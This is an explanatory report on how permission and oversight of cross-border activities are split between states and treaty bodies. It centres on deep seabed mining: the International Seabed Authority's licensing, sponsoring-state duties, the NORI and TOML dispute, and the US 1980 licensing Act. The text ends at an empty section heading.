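# National licensing and international oversight of frontier technologies: gaps, overlaps and proposed remedies

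## How permission and oversight are divided between states and international bodies

Governments control technologies whose effects cross borders mainly through national licensing and international oversight. A national regulator usually decides whether a particular company may fly an airliner, run a reactor or launch a satellite. International bodies, which states create by treaty, mostly write common standards, keep registers or send inspectors. The exception is deep seabed mining, where the international body itself grants permission. This division developed sector by sector during the twentieth century, without an overall design. It can leave an activity under no authority's control, or with two authorities claiming control. Several proposals for overseeing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) borrow from these older systems and may have the same faults.

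### What a licence does, and why states grant it

A licence is a permission without which an activity is unlawful. The authority grants it on conditions and can revoke it. It may also be called a permit, an authorisation or a certificate, and in seabed mining it takes the form of a contract. Most laws let people act and hold them liable afterwards for any harm, whereas a licensing law makes them wait until an official has reviewed their plan. The official therefore gets information early and can set the conditions. The power to revoke also gives the official leverage, since a company that has invested heavily in a mine or a reactor will usually fear losing its licence more than paying a fine.

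Under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS; FCDO, 1999), an approved mining plan gives the operator the exclusive right to a category of mineral in a stretch of seabed. The operator's contract can be changed or ended only on the treaty's terms. Prospecting needs no licence of this kind. A prospector must promise in writing to obey the rules and give the approximate location of the search, but gains no rights to the minerals, and competitors may search the same area.

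States usually hold the power to license and punish companies, partly as a matter of principle. Ryngaert's *The concept of jurisdiction in international law* calls the right to make and enforce laws "an essential component of statehood". The division is also practical, because treaties bind states, while companies answer to domestic law. In its 2011 advisory opinion, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area*, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea explained that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a state to sponsor each mining company so that private firms, which cannot join the treaty, still comply with it. Searches, seizures and prison sentences also require police and criminal courts, which the international bodies that oversee aircraft, reactors and the seabed do not have. Their inspectors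 can enter a site because a state has agreed to let them in.

### Whose law reaches whom

Ryngaert's *Jurisdiction* sums up the common understanding of the term as the legal authority of states to set and enforce rules, whether or not the conduct happens on their own territory. Lawyers divide this authority into making rules, judging cases and enforcing the result. These powers do not extend equally far abroad. A state can pass a law about what its citizens do in other countries, and its courts can often try them when they return, but its police cannot arrest anybody in another country unless that country agrees.

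States traditionally base jurisdiction on territory. They can also base it on nationality, which applies to companies as well as people. A firm ordinarily has the nationality of the country that registered it. The textbook publisher Lumen Learning, following the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law*, an American digest, adds acts abroad that have a direct impact at home. Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, uses the term to mean a state's competence over persons, property or events beyond its borders. Because jurisdiction can rest on several grounds, two or three states can easily have a lawful interest in the same event.

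Under UNCLOS, a ship on the high seas is subject to the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag state, the state that registered it, other than in exceptional cases. The flag state must keep a register, have a qualified surveyor examine each ship before registration and at intervals afterwards, and ensure that the officers are qualified. If another state has clear grounds to suspect that the flag state has neglected its duties, it may report the facts to the flag state, which must then investigate. A coastal state may exercise control up to 24 nautical miles from shore to prevent and punish breaches of its customs, tax, immigration and health laws. It may not impose its own rules on the design, construction, crewing or equipment of foreign ships passing through its territorial sea unless those rules give effect to generally accepted international standards; otherwise, ships might have to meet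 different construction rules in each coastal state.

Some places belong to no state. Rabitz (2023), in *Mining Beyond National Jurisdiction*, warns against treating Antarctica, the deep seabed and outer space simply as whatever lies outside national borders. States have given each a distinct legal regime and generally do not recognize claims of sovereignty there. A regulator who wants to reach a company in such a place cannot rely on territory, and has to rely on nationality, a vessel's flag or a treaty instead.

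### Who a treaty binds

A treaty binds its parties, the states that have joined it. Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980) provides that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a non-party without its consent. The non-party must accept an obligation expressly and in writing, but the law presumes that it consents to a right until it indicates otherwise. A state that has signed a treaty but still needs to ratify it is not yet a party, though it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it has made clear that it will not join. The legal commentary *Article 34* traces the rule on non-parties to the sovereignty and independence of states and adds that the rule is not absolute.

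The main exception is custom. A customary rule is one that states generally follow because they regard it as law, and Article 38 leaves room for a treaty rule to bind a non-party once it has become customary. The non-party is then bound by custom, not by the treaty. In licensing, custom can bind non-parties to a plain prohibition, but it is much harder to see how it could bind them to an application procedure or the powers of a particular council. Lawyers also dispute which treaty rules have become custom, and non-parties have an incentive to deny that status to rules they find inconvenient.

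Under the default rule in the FCDO text of the Vienna Convention, an amendment to a treaty does not bind an existing party that declines it. A treaty may set a different rule. Under UNCLOS, an amendment that deals only with deep-seabed mining takes effect for every party a year after three quarters of them have ratified it. When successive treaties cover the same subject, the later one prevails between two states that have joined both, wherever the treaties are incompatible. Between a state that has joined both and a state that has joined only one, the treaty they share governs. A government can therefore have incompatible obligations to two other states, and the Vienna Convention does not excuse it from responsibility to either.

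### Four ways of dividing the work

The main arrangements now in use are these:

- In deep-seabed mining the international body grants the permission, and a company needs a contract from the International Seabed Authority (ISA), which UNCLOS created. A state that has joined the treaty must sponsor the company, which means vouching for it and supervising it under national law.
- In civil aviation the international body sets standards and certifies nothing. States issue the certificates for aircraft and crews, and other states accept those that meet the standards.
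- In space the state authorises what its companies do, supervises them and answers for them to other states. No international body licenses the satellite itself, although one coordinates the radio frequencies it uses.
- For nuclear reactors the state licenses safety. International inspectors come for one narrow purpose, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

Only the seabed arrangement gives an international body a veto over an individual company. A state can also block a company by refusing to sponsor it, because UNCLOS does not require states to sponsor anyone, as ITLOS confirmed. Where an international body only writes standards, their force depends on what states do with them, and sometimes comes from a treaty the body did not help write. For example, UNCLOS requires civil aircraft crossing an international strait to observe the International Civil Aviation Organization's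 Rules of the Air.

### Gaps, overlaps and conflicts of authority

A gap is an activity or harm that no rule covers, or one covered by a rule that no authority can enforce. It matters which kind a critic means, because the remedies differ. Negotiators can fill the first kind of gap by writing a rule, but the second kind requires new member states, inspectors, or pressure on the company through another country.

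The most common causes of gaps in oversight are unfinished rules and states that have not joined the treaty. Treaty drafters often settle the principle and leave the detail to a body that has yet to meet. Article 145 of UNCLOS, in the FCDO text, requires the ISA to adopt rules against pollution and damage to seabed life but does not set out those rules. Until such a body finishes its work, applicants can ask for permission, but nobody can tell them what standard they have to meet. Even when the rules are complete, companies from a state outside the treaty may ignore them without their own government objecting.

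Definitions can also create gaps in oversight. The ITLOS judges decided which operations count as "activities in the Area" (the seabed beyond national jurisdiction). They included draining water from the ore and dumping waste at sea, partly because these operations are among the most dangerous to the environment and would otherwise have fallen outside the sponsoring state's responsibility. They excluded transport to shore and smelting metal on land. Excluding smelting does no comparable harm, because it is covered by the law of the country where it takes place.

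An overlap exists where two or more authorities have valid powers over the same activity. Overlaps can be deliberate and useful. For example, UNCLOS allows several states to prosecute unauthorised broadcasting from the high seas (pirate radio): the ship's flag state, the state of registry of an offshore installation, the broadcaster's own state, any state where people can receive the signal, and any state whose authorised radio suffers interference. The broadcaster can therefore still be prosecuted if the flag state does not act.

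A conflict of authority arises when two authorities each claim the right to decide and neither accepts the other's decision. A company may then hold a valid licence in one country but be breaking the law in another. Treaties can prevent this by naming a single decision-maker. For instance, after a collision on the high seas, only the state that issued a captain's certificate may withdraw it, even if the captain is a citizen of another country.

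Regulatory arbitrage means choosing the country or body to apply to because its rules are easier or faster. It is usually lawful. Overlapping powers encourage it when a company needs only one of several permissions, because it can apply to the most lenient authority. A company that needs all of them has to meet the strictest authority's terms. Arbitrage is a long-standing problem in shipping. UNCLOS forbids a ship to change flag during a voyage unless its ownership or registry really changes, and a ship that switches between two flags for convenience may be treated as stateless. However, an owner can still choose one state with undemanding rules and keep its flag. In seabed mining, Poisel (2012), in *Deep Seabed Mining*, stresses that the tribunal's opinion sets the same high standard of due diligence for all sponsoring states, developed or developing. Due diligence is a duty to take adequate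 measures against a breach, not a guarantee that none will occur. A common standard removes one reason to choose one state over another, although a small island state will still have fewer inspectors than a large industrial one.

### One company, three countries

A hypothetical mining firm is registered in country A, its parent company is in country B, and its ship flies the flag of country C. It wants to collect metal-bearing nodules from the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. B and C have joined UNCLOS.

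| Authority | If A is a party | If A is a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| Country A (registration) | Must sponsor the firm | Cannot sponsor; may issue a licence under its own law |
| Country B (parent company) | Must also sponsor, if the parent effectively controls the firm | Still responsible for making the firm respect the treaty |
| Country C (flag) | Registers and surveys the ship; does not license the mining | The same |
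| ISA | Reviews the plan and grants the contract | Grants no contract unless the firm finds a valid sponsor |

If state A is a party to the treaty, the firm needs approval from A, state B and the International Seabed Authority (ISA). It gains little from choosing a lenient state as A if B is strict.

If A has not joined UNCLOS, it is unclear whether B could sponsor the firm alone. Article 153 admits companies that have the nationality of a party *or* are under the effective control of one, which seems to allow it. However, the ITLOS judges wrote that every applicant must secure the sponsorship of its state of nationality, and also of the controlling state if the two differ. A cautious parent company would set up a new subsidiary in a country that has joined, which is harmless arbitrage if the new sponsor fulfils its duties.

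Now suppose that A passes its own mining law and licenses the firm. A breaks no treaty because it has joined none. But UNCLOS forbids recognition of any claim to seabed minerals made outside its own procedure, so B and C must treat the firm's title as invalid. This is a conflict of authority. A may license as it pleases unless the ban on appropriating the deep seabed has become a rule of customary law, which would bind A as well.

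B and C can still act. B has to ensure that companies under its nationals' effective control respect the seabed rules, and it can take action against the parent's directors and bank accounts at home. C has exclusive jurisdiction over the ship. Under Article 110 in the FCDO text, a foreign warship may board a merchant vessel on suspicion of piracy, slave trading, unauthorised broadcasting or lack of nationality, or under a power from another treaty. Mining without a contract is not one of these grounds. It is less clear that C has to use its jurisdiction, since the treaty places the duty mainly on states whose nationals carry out or control the mining. If the firm's parent and flag were also in A, the rule would still apply at sea, but nobody could enforce it there. The parties could still refuse to recognise the firm's title to ore that reached their markets.

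### Six questions to ask of any system

a. Who permits the activity? In the example three authorities did, and any of them could refuse.

b. Who sets the standard? A regulator often applies rules that it did not write and cannot change.

c. Who sees the data? The ISA has the right to inspect every installation used for mining in the Area. An authority without such a right depends on what the company or its government chooses to report.

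d. Who can stop the activity? The power to grant a licence does not always include the power to halt work quickly, and a contract with security of tenure narrows it further.

e. Who pays for damage? A sponsoring state that has taken all necessary and appropriate measures is not liable for its company's breach, which leaves the victims with the company and whatever money it has.

f. What happens with a non-party? Where an international body only sets standards, an outsider can copy them and go on licensing its own companies. Where the body grants the permission itself, an outsider's company escapes it altogether unless some other country has a hold on the parent, the ship or the market.

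## Seabed mining under the treaty: the Authority and the sponsoring state

The ISA can decide who mines the deep seabed because UNCLOS gives no state title to it. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's representative at the United Nations, warned the General Assembly that uncontrolled mining would enrich a few developed states and might end in war. *Governance Challenges of Deep Seabed Mining* (Pecoraro and Shah, 2026) traces the treaty's central idea, that the Area and its minerals are the common heritage of mankind, to that speech. The Assembly endorsed the idea in 1970, and UNCLOS made it binding in Part XI, its chapter on the Area. No state may claim any part of the Area, mining must benefit humankind as a whole, and states must share the proceeds fairly. Industrialised countries objected to some of Part XI, and a 1994 agreement on implementing it (the 1994 Agreement) weakened several provisions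 that favoured developing countries.

The ISA is based in Kingston, Jamaica, and its members are about 170 states and the European Union. All of them belong to its Assembly, which sets general policy and the budget. A Council of 36 states approves contracts. The Legal and Technical Commission (LTC), made up of 41 experts elected by the Council, reviews applications and checks contractors' work. A Secretariat runs daily business. UNCLOS also provides for the Enterprise, a mining company that the ISA would run. The Enterprise has an interim director-general but does not yet operate any mines.

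### One application, from certificate to extension

Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) is the Nauruan subsidiary of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company (TMC). Nauru (Naoero in recent court documents) is a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people. NORI wanted to explore the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico, for polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese.

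The company first needed a certificate of sponsorship, in which the state confirms that the applicant is its national or under its effective control and accepts the responsibilities that UNCLOS places on a sponsor. The applicant then sends the ISA a plan of work with evidence of its finances and technical ability. An applicant from an industrialised country ordinarily proposes an area large enough for two mines, and the ISA reserves half for the Enterprise or for developing countries. NORI applied for reserved areas, which is one reason a Nauruan subsidiary was useful to a Canadian investor.

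The LTC examines the plan and makes a recommendation to the Council, whose voting rules favour approval. If the LTC recommends approval, the Council can reject the plan only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its voting chambers, which represent groups such as the largest investors and the largest consumers of the metals. Some chambers have only four members, so two states can prevent a rejection that the other 34 support. If the Council does not decide in time, normally within 60 days, the plan is approved automatically. In practice, the Council has never voted on a contract, because it works by consensus.

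NORI's contract, signed on 22 July 2011, runs for 15 years and gives the company the exclusive right to explore about 75,000 square kilometres for nodules. In ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), the Seabed Disputes Chamber stressed that a contractor acquires no independent title to the minerals and may do only what UNCLOS, the ISA's rules and the contract expressly permit. To mine, NORI would have to apply again, under regulations that the ISA has yet to finish.

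A contractor that is not ready to mine when its contract ends can ask for up to five more years. Under the 1994 Agreement, it must show either that it tried in good faith to carry out its plan but could not finish for reasons beyond its control, or that market conditions do not yet justify mining. NORI applied on 19 January 2026 for an extension to July 2031. Pecoraro and Shah count 31 exploration contracts, covering roughly 1.5 million square kilometres of seabed. *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026), from the German research institute RIFS, confirms that the ISA has not authorised any mining.

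### What each authority must supervise

The ISA supervises contractors' work. Contractors send it annual reports and collect baseline data on the water, sediment and living things before anyone disturbs them. They must carry out an environmental impact assessment before larger tests, including any that sample more than 10,000 square metres of a nodule field. The Council can close areas to mining where substantial evidence points to serious harm, and can order a contractor to stop in an emergency. It can also suspend or end a contract for serious and persistent breaches.

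The sponsoring state supervises the company as a legal person. It must have laws that bind the company, officials who apply them and courts that can hear claims. It must also help the ISA enforce the contract. If the state withdraws its sponsorship, the company has up to six months to find another sponsor before it loses the contract. The powers of the ISA and the state overlap by design. The ISA can end the contract, and the state can act against the company's money and directors under its own law.

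Neither the ISA nor the sponsoring state can easily observe the work, which takes place several kilometres deep and days from port. Much of what the ISA knows comes from the contractors. In July 2026 the LTC's chair, Sissel Eriksen, told the Council that most contractors were carrying out their plans satisfactorily, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). She added that many had spent much less than projected and that many needed to explain better how their studies would support future impact assessments.

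### The 2011 opinion on what a sponsor owes

Nauru prompted the Seabed Disputes Chamber's 2011 advisory opinion. NORI and a second company, Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML), had applied to the ISA in 2008. In 2010 Nauru told the ISA that some developing countries could not afford the legal risks of a mining project, and proposed that the ISA ask the Chamber how far a sponsor's liability went. The ISA's Council asked the Chamber what sponsors must do, when they are liable, and what measures they must take to meet their responsibilities.

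The judges identified two kinds of duty for a sponsoring state. One is a general duty to use due diligence in making the company comply. The measures required change with scientific knowledge and increase with risk, so a sponsor must do more for mining than for prospecting. The state must adopt laws, regulations and administrative measures, not just sign a contract with the company, and must keep them in force for as long as the company holds its contract with the Authority.

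Other duties are direct, meaning the state must perform them itself whatever the company does. It must assist the ISA, apply best environmental practices and apply the precautionary approach (acting against a serious risk before the science is certain). It must also ensure that the company provides guarantees in case the ISA issues an emergency order, and that victims can claim compensation. Nauru would be in breach if it gave victims no way to sue, even if NORI had never caused any damage.

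The judges held rich and poor sponsors to the same standard, except where UNCLOS itself distinguishes between them, as it does for the reserved areas. They feared that companies from rich countries would otherwise set up subsidiaries in poor ones to benefit from easier rules, and that "sponsoring States of convenience" would spread as flags of convenience have in shipping. They allowed one qualification, because the precautionary approach, as states agreed it at Rio in 1992, depends partly on each state's capabilities. A poor sponsor therefore has a little more leeway in applying that approach, but it must still pass legislation and supervise its company.

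### Damage that nobody has to pay for

A contractor is liable for the actual amount of any damage that its wrongful acts cause. The sponsoring state is liable only if it failed in its own duties and that failure caused the damage.

Suppose a contractor unlawfully causes $500 million of damage to the seabed and has assets of only $50 million. If the sponsor had a sound law and enforced it properly, it owes nothing, and $450 million goes unpaid. The result is the same if the sponsor was careless but its carelessness made no difference to the accident. This is a gap in enforcement, because the contractor is liable for the full amount but no authority can collect money the contractor does not have. Pecoraro and Shah point out that the contractor is liable only for damage that can be attributed to a wrongful act or omission. An accident that happens although everyone has followed the rules therefore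 falls into the other kind of gap, where no rule requires anyone to pay.

The judges recognised this gap in 2011 but declined to fill it by making sponsors liable without fault. They suggested that the ISA consider a trust fund for damage that neither the contractor nor the sponsor covers. The ISA's draft mining regulations provide for such a fund, the Environmental Compensation Fund, to pay for preventing, limiting or repairing damage when the ISA cannot recover the cost from either. A 2019 draft would have financed it partly from a share of contractors' fees and penalties. A fund financed this way will be smallest when the first mines open and operators have the least experience, unless contractors pay a large sum in advance.

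A claim will also be hard to calculate. More than 90 per cent of the animal species found in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone have no formal scientific name, which makes it difficult to establish what a mine has destroyed, let alone what it was worth. *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, lists liability and environmental compensation among the issues that the Council left unresolved in March 2026. In July the United Kingdom asked the Council to add liability to its list of outstanding issues.

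### A small sponsor and a foreign parent

The liability problem is worse when the company's money is in another country. A second state must also sponsor the company if it effectively controls it, so its duty to sponsor depends on what "effective control" means. On a regulatory reading, a state controls a company that it has registered and that must obey its laws. On an economic reading, control lies with whoever owns the company, finances it and directs its decisions.

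Under the regulatory reading, Nauru's sponsorship of NORI is sufficient. The economic reading would also require Canada to sponsor NORI because of its parent company. Canada would then have to supervise NORI and answer for its own failures of diligence. It could refuse to sponsor NORI, and it has supported a moratorium on mining in the Area. In practice, the ISA has relied on registration and the sponsor's certificate, as the regulatory reading implies.

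Supporters of the economic reading argue that it places responsibility where the decisions are made and the assets are held. A court in Nauru can order NORI to pay, but NORI may have few assets, and its parent is legally a separate company. Supporters of the regulatory reading reply that developing countries need foreign capital to mine at all, and that requiring the consent of the investor's home state would give rich countries a veto over projects in areas that UNCLOS reserved for poor ones. Ownership is also an unreliable guide when a company's shares trade every day, as TMC's do on Nasdaq.

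In July 2026 the Council discussed a draft standard on effective control. It would define the term, list types of controllers, and set out what applicants should disclose and the order in which the LTC assesses the information. ENB reported that delegates supported a factual approach, which suggests that a certificate alone might no longer be enough. The Netherlands wanted the standard in place before the Council considers any mining application. The Council also has draft rules for contractors that change owner or nationality. ENB (2026) reported that one delegate proposed ending a contract in such cases only after a Council decision, not automatically. Statements of liability by parent companies, which would reach the assets directly, were still unsettled after the March session.

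According to Pecoraro and Shah, the ISA used to let firms from non-parties obtain sponsorship by setting up companies in member states. Now nationals of member states are using subsidiaries in a non-party to avoid the ISA. A test based on the parent company rather than the subsidiary would make both practices harder, provided that the parent's home state was willing to act.

### The two-year rule and the unfinished regulations

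If the ISA has not finished its mining regulations, the 1994 Agreement lets a state whose national intends to apply to mine ask the Council to complete them within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and a mining application is pending, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" the plan, based on UNCLOS and any rules the Council has provisionally adopted.

Nauru invoked the rule on NORI's behalf in June 2021, and the two years ended in July 2023 without regulations. States disagreed about whether the Council then had to approve an application, or whether its duty to consider a plan included the power to reject one that would harm the environment. Pecoraro and Shah take a view similar to the second, arguing that the treaty as a whole does not provide for mining regardless of the consequences. Nobody tested the point, because NORI had not submitted a mining application when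 the deadline passed, and the Council declared that commercial mining should not begin without regulations. In March 2025 TMC turned to the United States, which is not a party to the treaty. The company expected a US licensing decision by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

The deadline set by the two-year rule could not settle the disagreements over the regulations. The ISA has been drafting them since 2014, and in July 2026 delegates were working on the third revision of a consolidated text. Delegates are sharply divided over money. According to Pecoraro and Shah, proposals for a royalty on the value of the ore have ranged from 2–6 per cent to 40–70 per cent. States have not agreed how to distribute the proceeds or how to help developing countries whose mines on land would lose business.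 Oceans North, a Canadian conservation group, told the Council of an economic model in which those mines lose $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed production, far more than the ISA would earn. The commission meant to study such losses does not exist yet, because the Council again failed in July to agree how to elect the commission's members.

The environmental rules lack supporting data. The LTC is preparing thresholds for effects such as toxicity, turbidity, noise and light, above which a contractor would have to respond. Brazil warned that there is too little science to set some of these thresholds, and Switzerland said that others are still missing. The enforcement rules are also incomplete. According to ENB (2026), a draft regulation would let the ISA take remedial action when a contractor breaks its mining contract, but does not specify which organ would act or how.

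A dispute about whether mining should start at all underlies the technical problems. By the end of July, 46 countries had called for a moratorium or a precautionary pause. Others, including China, argue that finishing the regulations is the best response to states that would license mining on their own. Because the Council proceeds by consensus, either side can hold up the text. Contractors say they have reduced spending because the regulations are unfinished, so the delay also slows the collection of data needed for the regulations.

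On 24 July the Council agreed on a roadmap for the remaining work. *Beyond the Mining Code* (Hong, 2026) treats this as part of a wider change in the ISA from a forum for negotiation to a working regulator. The Assembly closed a week later without a set of regulations and again postponed a review of the ISA's performance (blue News, *Deep-sea mining*, 2026). The Council's next sessions run from 8 to 19 March and from 12 to 23 July 2027 (ENB, 2026).

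### NORI and TOML against the Authority

TMC's approach to the United States raised a question about the ISA contracts held by its subsidiaries NORI and TOML. Both had promised to obey the multilateral rules, and a sister company was now applying to mine outside them. In July 2025 the Council asked the Secretary-General to obtain information from contractors at risk of breaching their contracts, and told the LTC to pay specific attention to "direct or indirect actions" that conflicted with the UNCLOS framework.

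The Secretariat questioned every contractor in January 2026. All 21 replied that nothing had put them at risk of non-compliance, and NORI added that the inquiry was unlawful. The LTC then selected two contractors for further questions. On 16 March the Secretary-General wrote to NORI asking whether it had contributed, or planned to contribute, to anyone's appropriation of the Area outside UNCLOS, whether it had acted inconsistently with its exclusive rights, and whether it had shared exploration data with outsiders. The question about data could prove the most important, because the contract binds NORI, not its sister company, and the ISA therefore needs to identify something that NORI itself did or allowed.

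In April, NORI asked the LTC which procedure and criteria it was using. The chair replied that the LTC was not in session and that she could not take a position alone, but the deadline for NORI's answers remained 31 May. On 5 June, NORI and TOML filed claims against the ISA with the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the first contentious cases in the Chamber's history. The companies argued that the ISA had publicly identified them as possible offenders without notice, evidence or an opportunity to respond, and asked the Chamber to suspend the inquiry until the final judgment. They did not ask it to find that they had kept their contracts.

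On 29 June the Chamber's president called on both sides to avoid steps that might obstruct a later order. The ISA responded by suspending work on extending NORI's contract, although the contract was due to expire on 22 July. NORI wanted protection from the inquiry but did not want to lose its contract, and by 8 July the LTC had told the Chamber that it would resume work on the extension.

At the joint hearing in Hamburg on 2 and 3 July, the ISA argued that it had established no facts and taken no decisions, so the case was premature. It also relied on Article 189 of UNCLOS, which bars the judges from reviewing the ISA's discretionary powers or replacing its judgment with their own. NORI answered that the ISA has discretion to decide whether to investigate, but any investigation must be fair.

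In two unanimous orders of 18 July 2026, the judges accepted, at least for this stage, NORI's distinction between fair procedure and the discretion that Article 189 protects, and found the companies' claimed rights plausible. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026), the ISA's promises to behave fairly did not satisfy the judges because the promises were general, some of the companies' questions remained unanswered, and money cannot always make up for a lost chance to take part in a decision.

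The orders require the ISA to follow its legal framework, including due process, in both the inquiry and the extension procedure. It must tell each company what procedure applies and clarify the questions, so that the company can give a meaningful reply within a reasonable time. Both sides must cooperate and avoid aggravating the dispute. The judges refused to suspend the inquiry. They made no final decision on their jurisdiction or on whether the ISA has treated the companies unfairly. They were not asked to decide whether NORI or TOML breached its contract, so even a complete victory would not clear the companies of breach.

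Each side could claim partial success. The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions* (2026) presented the orders as an advance for the rule of law, while Greenpeace Canada (2026) emphasised the refusal to stop the investigation. The ISA's *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* noted that they did not prejudge the merits. The practical burden on the ISA is modest, since it only has to explain its questions before demanding answers.

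Two days after the orders, the Council extended three exploration contracts, held by a German federal institute, a Chinese association and NORI. Many delegations insisted on keeping the inquiry separate from the decision to extend. Brazil said that approval was not a finding on compliance, and a group of European states said that the ISA remained free to act on whatever the inquiry finds. Costa Rica and Chile thought that the Council should consider a contractor's record, including its good faith, when deciding on an extension. Greenpeace claimed that NORI's data had directly informed its sister company's American applications. If the inquiry confirms this, the Council will have extended the contract of a company that helped a rival licensing system. The ISA could still suspend or terminate the contract, but it would then have to prove a serious breach, whereas refusing an extension might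 have required less.

On 24 July the Council told the LTC to give the companies the relevant information by the end of the July 2027 session, and asked the Secretariat to report to the judges on compliance by 31 August 2026. Under that timetable, the companies might not have to answer the inquiry's main questions until two years after it began. The judges had not yet ruled on the merits when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reviewed the orders in November. TOML's contract was not one of the three that were extended. Its 15-year term began in January 2012 and ends in January 2027, before the Council next meets. NORI told the judges that under the ISA's procedures a contract continues until the Council can meet and decide, which should also protect TOML if its application is in order.

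### Promoter and regulator

The contractor in the NORI case considers the ISA too heavy-handed, but most outside critics consider it too lenient. *Managing conflicts of interest at the International Seabed Authority*, from U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, points out that the same organs write the rules, award the contracts and enforce them. The ISA must both enable mining and protect the seabed from it, and it expects to fund itself from mining revenue eventually. States that hold or sponsor contracts also sit on the bodies that supervise them. In 2025 nine such countries had members on the Assembly, the Council, the LTC and the Finance Committee at once, and in 2022 the Council's president also headed a contractor.

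U4 also criticises the ISA's secrecy. The LTC meets in private and reports briefly, and the ISA does not publish its contracts and generally gives no reasons in its published decisions. The secrecy matters more because the Council can rarely overturn an LTC recommendation. The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, which campaigns for a moratorium, told the Council in July that if the ISA cannot regulate contractors during exploration, it is not ready to regulate mining.

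The ISA's Secretariat has denied the allegations of misconduct that several newspapers have published. In July, its Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, also denied that the Secretariat had moved money between budget lines beyond the permitted 15 per cent, a concern raised by the Finance Committee. She referred to the auditors' report, but Canada observed that the committee had found issues the auditors did not mention. On safeguards, she has called for rules that are "science-based, implementable, and enforceable". Before the Chamber, the ISA's lawyers argued that it is the body best placed and best informed to judge compliance, but accepted that it is subject to judicial review.

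This reply is partly persuasive. The double mandate comes from UNCLOS, so the ISA could not give up either half without an amendment, and U4 accepts that many of the structural risks are outside the ISA's control. U4 also describes risks and does not try to establish whether anyone acted corruptly. But denying misconduct does not answer a complaint about structure, because an honest official can still hold two conflicting roles. The ISA could publish contracts and the reasons for its decisions without changing the treaty. U4 found no mechanism for independently investigating the allegations, and the Chamber only partly fills that role. Only member states, the ISA and contractors can bring cases there, so a company can sue if the ISA treats it unfairly, but an environmental group that thinks the ISA is too lenient has to persuade a government to sue.

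## Seabed mining outside the treaty: the United States licence

The United States licenses mining in the Area under the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which Congress passed in 1980, while states were still negotiating UNCLOS. Congress meant the act as a temporary measure to give American companies exploring the Pacific nodule fields some legal security. One of its stated purposes, quoted in *Are UNCLOS States Parties Ready to Meet their Obligation to Ensure*, a commentary from UiT, the Arctic University of Norway, was to encourage a treaty that would define the principle of "the common heritage of mankind". The treaty followed two years later, but the United States never ratified it, and the act stayed in force. Because the United States is not a party, it also cannot sponsor a company for an ISA contract, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Seabed Mining in Areas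 Beyond National Jurisdiction*.

### What the 1980 Act requires

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Department of Commerce, administers the Act. It can issue an exploration licence, initially for ten years, and a commercial recovery permit, initially for twenty. Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that exploration covers surveys, environmental baseline studies and possibly limited sampling, while large-scale mining needs the recovery permit. Only US citizens qualify, but a company incorporated in the United States counts as a citizen whoever owns it, so a Canadian firm's US subsidiary can apply.

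NOAA first examines the applicant, which must show that it can pay for the work and will have the necessary technology. The company need not already own a ship or a collector, because NOAA's regulations, quoted by UiT, require only "a reasonable expectation of obtaining" the technology. If the applicant and its plan pass, NOAA certifies the application, but certification does not allow any work to begin.

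Before it issues a licence or permit, NOAA must also make five findings about the activity itself:

- It will not unreasonably interfere with other states' freedoms of the high seas.
- It will not conflict with a treaty obligation of the United States.
- It is not likely to lead to armed conflict.
- It is not likely to have a significant adverse effect on the environment.
- It will not pose an inordinate threat to life and property at sea.

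None of these findings depends on the ISA's consent, or directly on whether the ISA has already contracted the same seabed to another company.

In the Act, Congress disclaimed any American sovereignty over the seabed or ownership of its minerals, and asserted only the power to regulate US citizens and ships exercising a freedom of the high seas. An American licence is therefore exclusive only against other US citizens and companies from countries that have agreed to respect it. If a Chinese company with an ISA contract collected nodules from the same site, the American licence holder would have no right under the Act to stop it.

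### Reciprocating states and the first four licences

Congress expected other industrialised countries to pass similar laws, and the Act provides for mutual recognition between national licensing systems without an international body. The US government can designate a foreign country as a reciprocating state if that country regulates its own miners in a compatible way and recognises American licences. In return, NOAA may not issue a licence that conflicts with one the other country has already granted.

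In 1982 the United States, Britain, France and West Germany agreed on how to deal with overlapping licence applications. In 1984 the same four, with Belgium, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands, signed a Provisional Understanding in which each promised not to license seabed that another had already licensed. All of them except the United States have since joined UNCLOS, which forbids its parties to recognise mining rights obtained outside the ISA. Companies from those countries now seek mining rights from the ISA, and the Act does not protect ISA contracts as it protects the licences of reciprocating states.

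NOAA issued four exploration licences in 1984, to the consortia Ocean Minerals Company, Ocean Management, Ocean Mining Associates and Kennecott. *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (Alberts and Alegría) reports that the holders gave up two in the 1990s and that the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin still holds the other two. Nobody has mined under any of them. The Center for Biological Diversity, an American conservation group that is suing NOAA, calls TMC USA's application the first under the Act to propose exploration at sea. If so, NOAA has had licence holders for four decades but has almost no experience of supervising exploration at sea.

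### The order of 2025 and the rule of 2026

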